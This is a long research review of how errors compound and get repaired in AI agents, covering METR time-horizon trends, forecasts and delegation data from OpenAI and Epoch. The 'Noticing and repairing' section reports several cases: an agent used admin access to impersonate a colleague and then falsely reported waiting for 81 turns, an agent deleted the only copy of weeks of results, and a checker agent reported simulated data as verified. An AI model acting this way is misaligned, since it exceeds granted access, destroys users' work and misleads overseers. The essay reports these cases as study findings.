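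In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models did 6.1 percentage points worse when they saw their own failed program, but no worse when they saw correct solutions to other tasks. The paper concludes that the harm comes specifically from a model's own errors. But the failed program was also an attempt at the same task, which may explain some of the harm. Of the three sizes tested, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better by starting afresh, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion.

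Evidence on newer models is thin. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) collected examples of GPT-5.2 carrying over errors from its own earlier replies, but these don't show how often this happens. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. The correlation between the two was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so it could fail even problems it normally got right. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell. Together with the small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though, they suggest that self-conditioning is weaker in stronger reasoning models but still present.

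### The same model on the same task

Evidence about agents has to come from the mistakes they make themselves, because nobody plants errors in their real work. The largest collection of these mistakes is TRAVERSE, which Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line computer use, and biological data analysis. In the first two fields, human annotators labelled every step as right or wrong based on what the agent knew at the time.

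| | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next step is wrong, software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Chance that the next step is wrong, computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

An error thus appears to make another one 11 to 14 times as likely. But hard tasks produce many errors and easy tasks few, so errors will cluster even if none of them affects any other. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in 95 runs out of 100, and 50% wrong in the other five because those tasks are too hard for it. Within each run, every step is independent of the one before. When the runs are pooled, an error follows a correct step 2.3% of the time and a wrong step 37% of the time, a sixteenfold difference. The same mixing of easy and hard tasks that makes errors appear to cause more errors here can also make METR's hazard rates appear to fall.

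Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out task difficulty and model ability as explanations for why one run went better than another. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) made this comparison using the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involved everyday and professional software, such as calendars and online shops. In 515 cases, a model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Those attempts differed only in the randomness in how the model picks its words.

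Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and called any use of another tool off-path. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compares calls within the same run, so it accounts for some runs going off-path more often than others.

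This is better evidence of drift than the raw figures from TRAVERSE, but an unusual tool call isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that needs to read six web pages, on a task where most successful runs read none, will make six off-path calls in a row without making a mistake. The effect was also nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7), so agents must be able to succeed despite most drifting.

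Lee also examined when successful and failed runs began to differ. Halfway through, both had kept to the usual tools about equally, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end. This is evidence against the idea that a single early mistake dooms a run. It is consistent with gradual drift, but also with an agent that starts trying unusual tools because it is already in trouble for some other reason. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved property of a run could cause both the drift and the failure. To settle the question, Lee proposes copying a run when it starts to drift, steering one copy back to the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

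In both datasets, wrong steps seem to come in short bursts. In software engineering, a wrong step has a 40.4% chance of being followed by another, so a burst lasts 1.7 steps on average. In computer use, the average is 2.4 steps. In the worst case of imitation theory, a burst would last for the rest of the run. The damage can remain even after the agent returns to correct steps. In 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step was correct in itself.

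### Noticing and repairing

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the office chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for Alex to reply. Waiting is reasonable after sending a question, so almost none of those turns would look like a mistake on its own.

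In TRAVERSE, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after making a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. The software agents overlooked the mistake while reasoning in 76% of cases, but they had tests, which fail when the code is wrong and pass once it is right. Computer-use agents usually realised that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a repair.

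Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery figures as indicative because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The annotators marked a step as wrong only if it led away from every route to a solution, so agents probably correct a larger share of their errors if small slips are counted. The figures also exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs in which no single mistake decided the outcome.

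An agent can also pass a task and leave damage behind. One agent in TRAVERSE ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of results from weeks of computing. It then finished the job, and the benchmark recorded a success.

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied how failures develop in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A language model, Claude, read each run and traced the failure to its source. The fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent acting as a checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

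Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same trouble came back in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

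These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the study included only runs that failed. If an agent's response to a mistake had worked, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The systems are also older, from collections published in 2025. No human has yet checked a sample of Claude's annotations, though in 59% of the runs that could be compared, they placed the fault within one step of the decisive mistake marked in the human labels. Some of the failures were unrelated to an agent's judgement. In 45% of the runs in one group, a content filter cut off the lead agent, and the surrounding software then nearly always printed a final answer that no agent had written.

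Both studies trace the effects of mistakes, whereas the HORIZON benchmark measures how success changes as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took tasks in four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and added subtasks one at a time. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet coped with the first few additions in most areas, but then their success rates dropped sharply. The drop came earlier for websites and robots than for operating systems and databases.

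Success that holds up and then collapses points to a rising hazard rate, whereas Hamilton found a Weibull shape below 1 in METR's data, which means a falling one. HORIZON extends the same kind of task, so its curves are less likely than METR's to reflect a changing mix of tasks. But the hazard rate could rise for reasons other than earlier errors. When a language model sorted the failed runs by cause, planning errors were prominent, along with forgotten instructions and lost information. Accumulated error was a separate category, as when a database agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table and every later figure is wrong as a result. A task with more parts is harder to plan from the outset, and an agent can forget an instruction without having made an earlier mistake.

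### Sound, contaminated, failed

A small model with three states helps estimate how much recovery matters. A run is sound if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one but could still succeed, and failed if it can no longer succeed. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run becomes sound again with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

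When errors are rare, most surviving runs are sound, so at each step a share of about *q* of them becomes contaminated. If *c* is the share that is contaminated at any moment, a share of (*r* + *b*)*c* leaves that state at each step, by recovering or by failing. The two flows balance when *c* is about *q*/(*r* + *b*). Since contaminated runs fail at the rate *b*, the long-run hazard rate per step is

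$$\text{hazard} \approx \frac{q\,b}{r+b}$$

Errors occur at rate *q*, and a share *b*/(*r* + *b*) of them end in failure. The table uses an error rate *q* of 1% and a failure rate *b* of 2%. A run counts as successful if it is sound when it ends.

| Chance of recovery per step (*r*) | Errors that end in failure | Long-run hazard per step | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 69 |
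| 0.02 | 50% | 0.5% | 125 |
| 0.08 | 20% | 0.2% | 330 |
| 0.18 | 10% | 0.1% | 680 |
| 0.38 | 5% | 0.05% | 1,370 |

Raising *r* from 0 to 0.18 cuts the hazard rate tenfold, even though the agent makes errors just as often. To get the same gain without recovery, developers would have to raise step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%.

The failure rate *b* affects the long-run hazard only if the agent can recover from its errors. If *r* is 0, lowering *b* doesn't change the long-run hazard in this example, since all contaminated runs eventually fail. If *r* is much larger than *b*, halving *b* nearly halves the hazard, because the agent has more time to find the error before the error does lasting harm.

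In TRAVERSE, computer-use agents made errors after a correct step 1.8 times as often as software agents (5.3% against 3.0%), but their first mistakes were 2.9 times as likely to end in failure (81% against 28%). As a rough estimate, the difference in recovery accounts for more of the performance gap than the difference in step accuracy, though the tasks and agents also differed in other ways.

Developers can train agents to recover from mistakes, but the gains so far are modest. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trained agents to return to an earlier point when they were stuck. Using this ability within a single attempt raised success by 1.3 percentage points on simulated household tasks and by 10.9 on Sokoban, a puzzle where one bad push can trap a box permanently. Giving untrained agents the same option had mixed effects. In *TraceGraph* (2026), a program detected when an agent fixing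 real software faults had reached a situation where earlier runs tended to get stuck. Making the agent's next choices more random at that point raised success from 40.4% to 43.5%, and adding a note to its context raised it to 42.9%. These gains are small next to the tenfold cut in the table, but unlike tests, neither method gave the agent a better way to tell whether its work was right.

The model treats all errors alike, but real ones differ. Irreversible errors keep the hazard rate above some minimum, however good recovery gets. Errors that nobody notices have an *r* near zero, while an error that makes a test fail may be repaired at the next step, so averaging the two can be misleading.

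Even so, the model shows how errors could compound while the half-life appears constant. The hazard rate starts at zero, as in the earlier example of an agent that survives its first slip, but with *r* at 0.18 most of its rise happens within about five steps. Over a job of several hundred steps, the success curve is almost exactly exponential. Good recovery therefore makes the curve look like Ord's, even though every failure in the model begins with an error that makes a fatal one possible.

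Recovery also reduces the number of steps an agent spends in a contaminated state. If an agent makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps, none of them fatal, and never recovers, it spends an average of 307 steps of a 900-step run in that state. If its chance of recovering at each step, *r*, is 0.18, the average falls to about five.

On present evidence, distribution shift is real but usually temporary. Planted errors cause further errors, though less so in models that reason than in those that don't. Agents' departures from the usual path cluster even when the model and the task are the same. But none of these studies measured whether the number of contaminated steps grows with the square of a run's length, and software agents that had tests recovered from most of their first mistakes. The trading firm can't make its agent less likely to be misled by its own errors, but it can write tests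 that catch them, which help whether or not the agent would have noticed the errors itself.

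## Why time horizons grow, and whether the theory can forecast it

The error and recovery rates in the last section describe one agent at one date. To forecast autonomy, we need to know how these rates change from one model to the next. The main evidence for that is METR's chart of time horizons against release dates.

### The record so far

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite, and the recent trend became steeper.

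| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept its original estimates for models from before 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, or growing about tenfold a year. They reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

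Some of the steepening in January came from the change in tasks. On the enlarged suite, the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models were released 21 months apart. Over that period the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the enlarged one, so the doubling time dropped from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

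The doubling time depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. The estimate rose from 89 days in January to 110 in November, but METR changed the tasks again in between, so we can't tell from these figures whether growth slowed.

Time horizons have grown similarly on other tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and found that horizons doubled every 4.8 months. The horizons were much longer than METR's, at 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

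### Why the slope is steadier than the level

METR calculates its trend as if the human time for each task were exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in those times and recalculated everything that depends on them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

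The slope is steadier because a constant percentage error does not affect it. If METR's workers were all 2.3 times slower than the professionals they represent, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and every point on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance. That error would shift the date when agents reach a given horizon by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by about eight months if they double every seven.

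An error in measured task length doesn't cancel out of the doubling time if it grows with task length. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger workers. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Measured horizons rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If the people who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the 27-hour tasks would have taken the slower workers 54 hours. The rise would then be 5.8 doublings, or one every 3.5 months.

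Ability can also improve unevenly while the doubling time stays steady. Models could cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes with little improvement in ability. If horizons have doubled at least as fast since models crossed it, ability has probably been improving faster.

### Whether the curve produces the trend

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that METR's method would make almost any progress look exponential. It argues that once METR assumes an S-shaped curve, each additional task a new model solves will extend the straight line on the logarithmic chart. As evidence, it calculates horizons from each model's overall score alone, ignoring which tasks the model solved, and gets the same trend.

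A METR employee replied in the comments that the S-shaped curve makes little difference. Replacing it with a straight line still gave exponential growth, even though the line fitted some models very badly. Another commenter estimated success rates near each task length without assuming any overall shape, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. The essay's author accepted that the S-shaped curve probably didn't matter.

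The employee's explanation was that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The tasks in METR's early 2026 suite ranged from one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread perfectly evenly, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to the score. Another commenter's figures are close to this. Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, and Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon.

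That commenter worried that many benchmarks would show exponential growth if researchers converted their scores into human time in this way. The conversion does explain why a five-point gain looks dramatic, but the longer tasks do take people longer, and the method doesn't force scores to rise steadily. If models stopped improving for a year, the chart would be flat for that year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

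The curve has more influence on the horizons at other success rates. METR (2026) acknowledged that a more flexible curve would be better. It had kept the simpler one partly to make the method easy to understand, and partly because it added the 80% horizon as little more than a robustness check.

The choice of tasks is harder to defend. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons fell for most of 2025. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which developers were already training their models to do. The trend on such tasks may be steady partly because developers spent steadily on training for them.

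### What the theory converts

If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the horizon is the same thing as halving the hazard rate. Let *d* be the date, *D* the doubling time and *λ* (lambda) the hazard rate. Then

$$h(d) = h_0\,2^{d/D} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda(d) = \lambda_0\,2^{-d/D}$$

Exponential growth in horizons is therefore equivalent to an exponential fall in the failure rate. The formula converts between horizon and failure rate, but it doesn't explain why the failure rate falls or provide a value for *D*.

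How much the hazard rate falls as the time horizon grows depends on the assumed curve. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts the hazard rate at any given task length by only 34%, compared with 50% in the half-life model. As the horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours, the failure rate on one-hour tasks would have fallen from 50% to 2.5% in the half-life model, 5.6% on METR's curve and 9.1% on this Weibull curve.

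Nor can the trend show whether the failure rate fell because of rarer errors, better recovery or slower damage.

Imitation theory links errors to the amount of training data. With ten times as many recordings of an expert, Foster and colleagues' limit on the failure rate falls tenfold if the expert acts consistently, and perhaps only threefold if the expert's actions vary. But these are upper limits for pure imitators, and the theory can't predict how much data developers will collect or how well an agent will learn from its own practice.

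### Where the fall in failures might come from

In one proposed explanation, each task is a set of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool. The time a person needs for a task is then roughly proportional to its number of subtasks, and the agent's hazard rate is the share of the pool that the agent can't yet do. Training shrinks this share, because an agent rarely fails at something it has practised many times. If the share falls by a fixed percentage each time the training data double, and developers increase the data exponentially, horizons also grow exponentially.

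The computer chip industry offers a parallel. Moore's law describes a trend over time, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, without explaining it. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law doesn't fully explain the fall either, but it predicts that costs will fall more slowly if production slows.

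Suppose that the horizon is proportional to the amount of relevant training data raised to the power *a*, and that developers multiply the data by *g* every year. The doubling time in months is then

$$D = \frac{12\,\ln 2}{a\,\ln g}$$

Developers can expand practice on automatically graded tasks perhaps tenfold a year, but only until it takes up a large share of their computing power. After that, practice can grow only as fast as total computing power, perhaps fourfold a year. Once developers have bought most of the available chips, hardware improvements might allow growth of only 1.5-fold a year. If *a* is 1, the time horizon doubles every 3.6, 6 and about 20 months at these three rates.

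The first two roughly match the record. Before 2024, training compute and horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year, and horizons now grow about tenfold a year. But a model with an adjustable *a* can match many records. Nobody has measured the pool of subtasks or found a good way to count "relevant data" when some of it comes from books and some from practice. The account also leaves out gains that need no new training data, such as the higher success rate from letting a model reason for longer before it acts.

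The evidence for the timing is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it had clearly accelerated on several measures, and the acceleration seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Those models learned through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and wanted to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

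If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration by growing from a small share of compute to a large one, growth should slow when that share stops rising. Some forecasters expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no clear sign of a slowdown, though a trend fitted over many months would be slow to reflect a recent change.

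AI systems may now also be speeding up their own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

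Reinforcement learning may have made progress easier at the same time, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates this effect from that of AI labour. The more of the speed-up came from easier progress, the weaker the evidence that AI labour is driving it. Davidson also argues that a twofold speed-up that owed little to extra compute rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

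### Horizons without limit

Better recovery might make horizons grow faster than exponentially. In the earlier model, a text goes off course with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, so the chance of being on course levels off at *r*/(*e* + *r*). If *r* is greater than *e*, this level is above 50%, and the 50% horizon is infinite.

Here is what happens as recovery improves and the error rate stays at 1% per step:

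| Chance of recovery per step (*r*) | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 0.5% | 92 |
| 0.9% | 156 |
| 0.99% | 264 |
| 1% or more | No limit |

If *r* improved steadily, the time horizon would grow slowly, then rapidly, and then jump to infinity, and no trend fitted to the early points would predict that jump.

The jump requires every error to be repairable. If *r* is 10% but one step in 10,000 has a fatal error, the 50% horizon is about 6,000 steps, and doubling it requires roughly halving the rate of fatal errors. Recovery can therefore make the horizon grow quickly for a while, but after that the horizon depends on the errors the agent can't recover from.

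Cotra gave a different reason why long tasks may get easier. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up, but a month-long project consists largely of shorter jobs. Agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

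Because errors compound, something also has to check the parts. An agent with a 50% chance on each of 50 parts has about a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of getting them all right. If a checker rejects 99% of bad parts and accepts all the good ones, and the agent redoes each rejected part until it passes, the chance rises to 61% with about 100 attempts in all. But this assumes that each attempt has a 50% chance regardless of earlier failures. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those would not have helped.

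Evidence on the Weibull shape (*k*) counts against the idea that recovery from errors is about to remove the limit. If it were, newer models' success curves should level off on long tasks, which would lower *k*. Hamilton found no such trend, and the shared slope that predicted best in METR's test also outperformed METR's standard version on 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures. Models seem to have improved by shifting the same curve towards longer tasks.

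This evidence is weak, though, because noise and the mix of easy and hard tasks also affect *k*. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours in early 2026, so it couldn't show a levelling-off beyond that point.

Whether *k* stays constant matters even more when comparing models with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human professionals. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Human success falls slowly with task length, so a small shift in the model's success curve greatly changes the length at which it crosses the human curve. With a *k* of 0.6 for the model and 0.37 for people, each doubling of the model's horizon multiplies this crossing point by about six. If the model's *k* fell towards 0.37, that factor would grow without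 limit. But pooling people of differing ability may distort the human curve, so the crossing point is less certain than either trend.

Growth can also be faster than exponential in calendar time while *k* stays the same, if the hazard rate falls by a larger percentage each year. The doubling time has shortened since 2019, which seems to fit this pattern. This could be the start of continuous acceleration, for example because AI speeds up AI research, or a single change of pace when reinforcement learning became widely used. METR reported that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but that test used only models released up to March 2025, before most of the new data.

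### Forecasts and outcomes

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra extrapolated from the best model's horizon at the time, which was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

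Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 27-hour horizon METR reported in November is close to the January forecast and far below the March revision. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the revision was about tasks like those in the old suite. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, agents would have longer horizons on the old kind. Cotra had also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure horizons that long.

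Simple extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite, would have given these forecasts for a year later:

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 165 days (since 2023, original tasks) | 25 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, enlarged suite) | 37 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024, enlarged suite) | 92 hours |
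| METR's measurement | 27 hours |

The trend based on the most recent data did worst, but the starting point was as uncertain as the slope. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, so the 25-hour forecast becomes a range of 13 to 56 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 68 hours by November, or 39 hours if we use METR's noise-corrected estimate of 6 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.6.

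Forecasts of much faster growth were too high for 2025. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could have brought an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring, included a faster-than-exponential curve with an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6's was still only a little over an hour the following February. Yet by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the same scenario, even though the scenario had overestimated horizons.

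Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap exists because the extrapolation was too high. Two months later, METR's highest *50%* horizon was only 27 hours, and METR's curve would give such a model an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. That is still 27 times OpenAI's figure, so even a correct forecast of METR's chart could badly overstate what agents do in practice.

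More data of the same kind may not show which trend to extrapolate. Moss fitted four trend models to METR's results and found that they matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

None of these forecasts starts from an error rate. A forecast based on the half-life model would need to predict how fast the hazard rate would fall. The obvious source for that prediction is METR's trend, and using it would give the same result as simply extrapolating that trend.

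Error theory can contribute more to forecasts of reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the success curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon will reach 27 hours well after the 50% horizon did. The delay is 22 months in the half-life model, 28 months on METR's curve, and 37 months on a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. Counting from November 2026, these delays give dates between September 2028 and December 2029, a 15-month spread that comes entirely from the choice of curve.

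## How long agents are left alone in real work

The time horizons discussed so far come from test tasks, which have clear instructions, a clean starting point and usually a program to score the result. Real jobs often lack all three. This difference between the test suite and the jobs a company delegates is a second kind of distribution shift, and it exists before the agent has done anything. A horizon measured on the suite may therefore be a poor guide to the company's work, just as accuracy on a human driver's recordings was a poor guide to how the system trained on them would drive.

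### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which tracks how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, describes the method. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human intervention:

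| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can estimate a rough time horizon from these by treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. With METR's curve, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every 5 months. With a Weibull curve, it rises from 35 minutes to about the same 2.2 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. These rates are similar to the growth METR measured, but 2.2 hours is only about a twelfth of 27 hours.

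The two measures count different things, though. Nobody can step in during METR's tests. OpenAI doesn't count a task if a researcher steps in for any reason, even if the agent would have finished it alone. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Many of the tasks that agents didn't complete alone must therefore have succeeded with help.

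Results also varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presents the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which overlooks the tasks that succeeded with help. One likely reason for the difference is that new code builds on earlier code, so errors can carry over. Monitoring can go on for days, but each check starts from fresh readings, so a missed fault need not spoil the next check.

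Completion rates differ so much between kinds of work that a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate only serving code in March, and 39% monitoring and 61% serving code in October, the completion rate rises from 25% to 46% although the agents are no better. That is nearly the whole rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Monitoring was one of the kinds of agent work that grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

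### Thirty-three times too long?

Naam argues from the same data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam takes models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model, and converts them into the time horizons METR would be expected to measure. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This comparison is fairer than the 133-fold gap in the last section because it uses the same models on both sides instead of an extrapolation for the best model at the time.

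The two October figures in the table support Naam's figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's 80% horizon. Extending METR's curve down from them gives 16 minutes, and a Weibull curve gives 10.

One of the three objections Naam records is that the index may not be the right measure. Changing it would make little difference to the size of the gap, which is still 27-fold on METR's own curve. But Epoch AI has good evidence that equal scores on the index don't mean equal performance at work, from testing models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models have to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people.

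*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly tied on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

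A model can average 82% without a single pass. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. METR's pass-or-fail scoring would record a near miss as a failure, even though a manager would see it as a useful draft that someone still has to finish.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Epoch's results give this some support, and Naam had little Anthropic data to test it with. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is 18 months of progress, which would be a large lead for one company. Naam's comparison also matches models, so better models alone would not explain the gap.

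The last objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that can't work, or to fix a fault in a system the agent has no access to. A few such tasks have a huge effect on the 80% horizon. This table takes an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's curve and adds tasks that no agent could do:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon | Success on tasks of 2.8 hours |
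|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 hours | 87% |
| 15% | 1.1 hours | 74% |
| 19% | 10 minutes | 71% |
| 20% or more | None | 70% or less |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. But the agent would still complete 71% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, while OpenAI measured 46%. Impossible tasks could explain the 46% as well only if they made up nearly half of what researchers delegate.

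OpenAI and METR may also be measuring task length with workers who know the code to different degrees. In METR's code-fix comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, its 2.2-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to 11 to 40 hours for METR's workers, a range that includes the 27 hours on METR's curve. At 80% success, 12 minutes becomes 1 to 3.6 hours, still short of METR's 5.4. Familiarity with the code could therefore explain the gap at 50% and much of it at 80%. A wider mix of easy and hard tasks in real work would explain some of the rest, because it makes the success curve shallower.

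The kind of feedback an agent gets probably matters too. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where a program can measure progress within minutes. Models also designed evaluations, which METR's staff judged useless. That work has no such quick measure of progress, and a fault in an evaluation may go unnoticed until someone relies on it. The same is true of much of Epoch's work and a good deal of research at OpenAI.

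### What users allow

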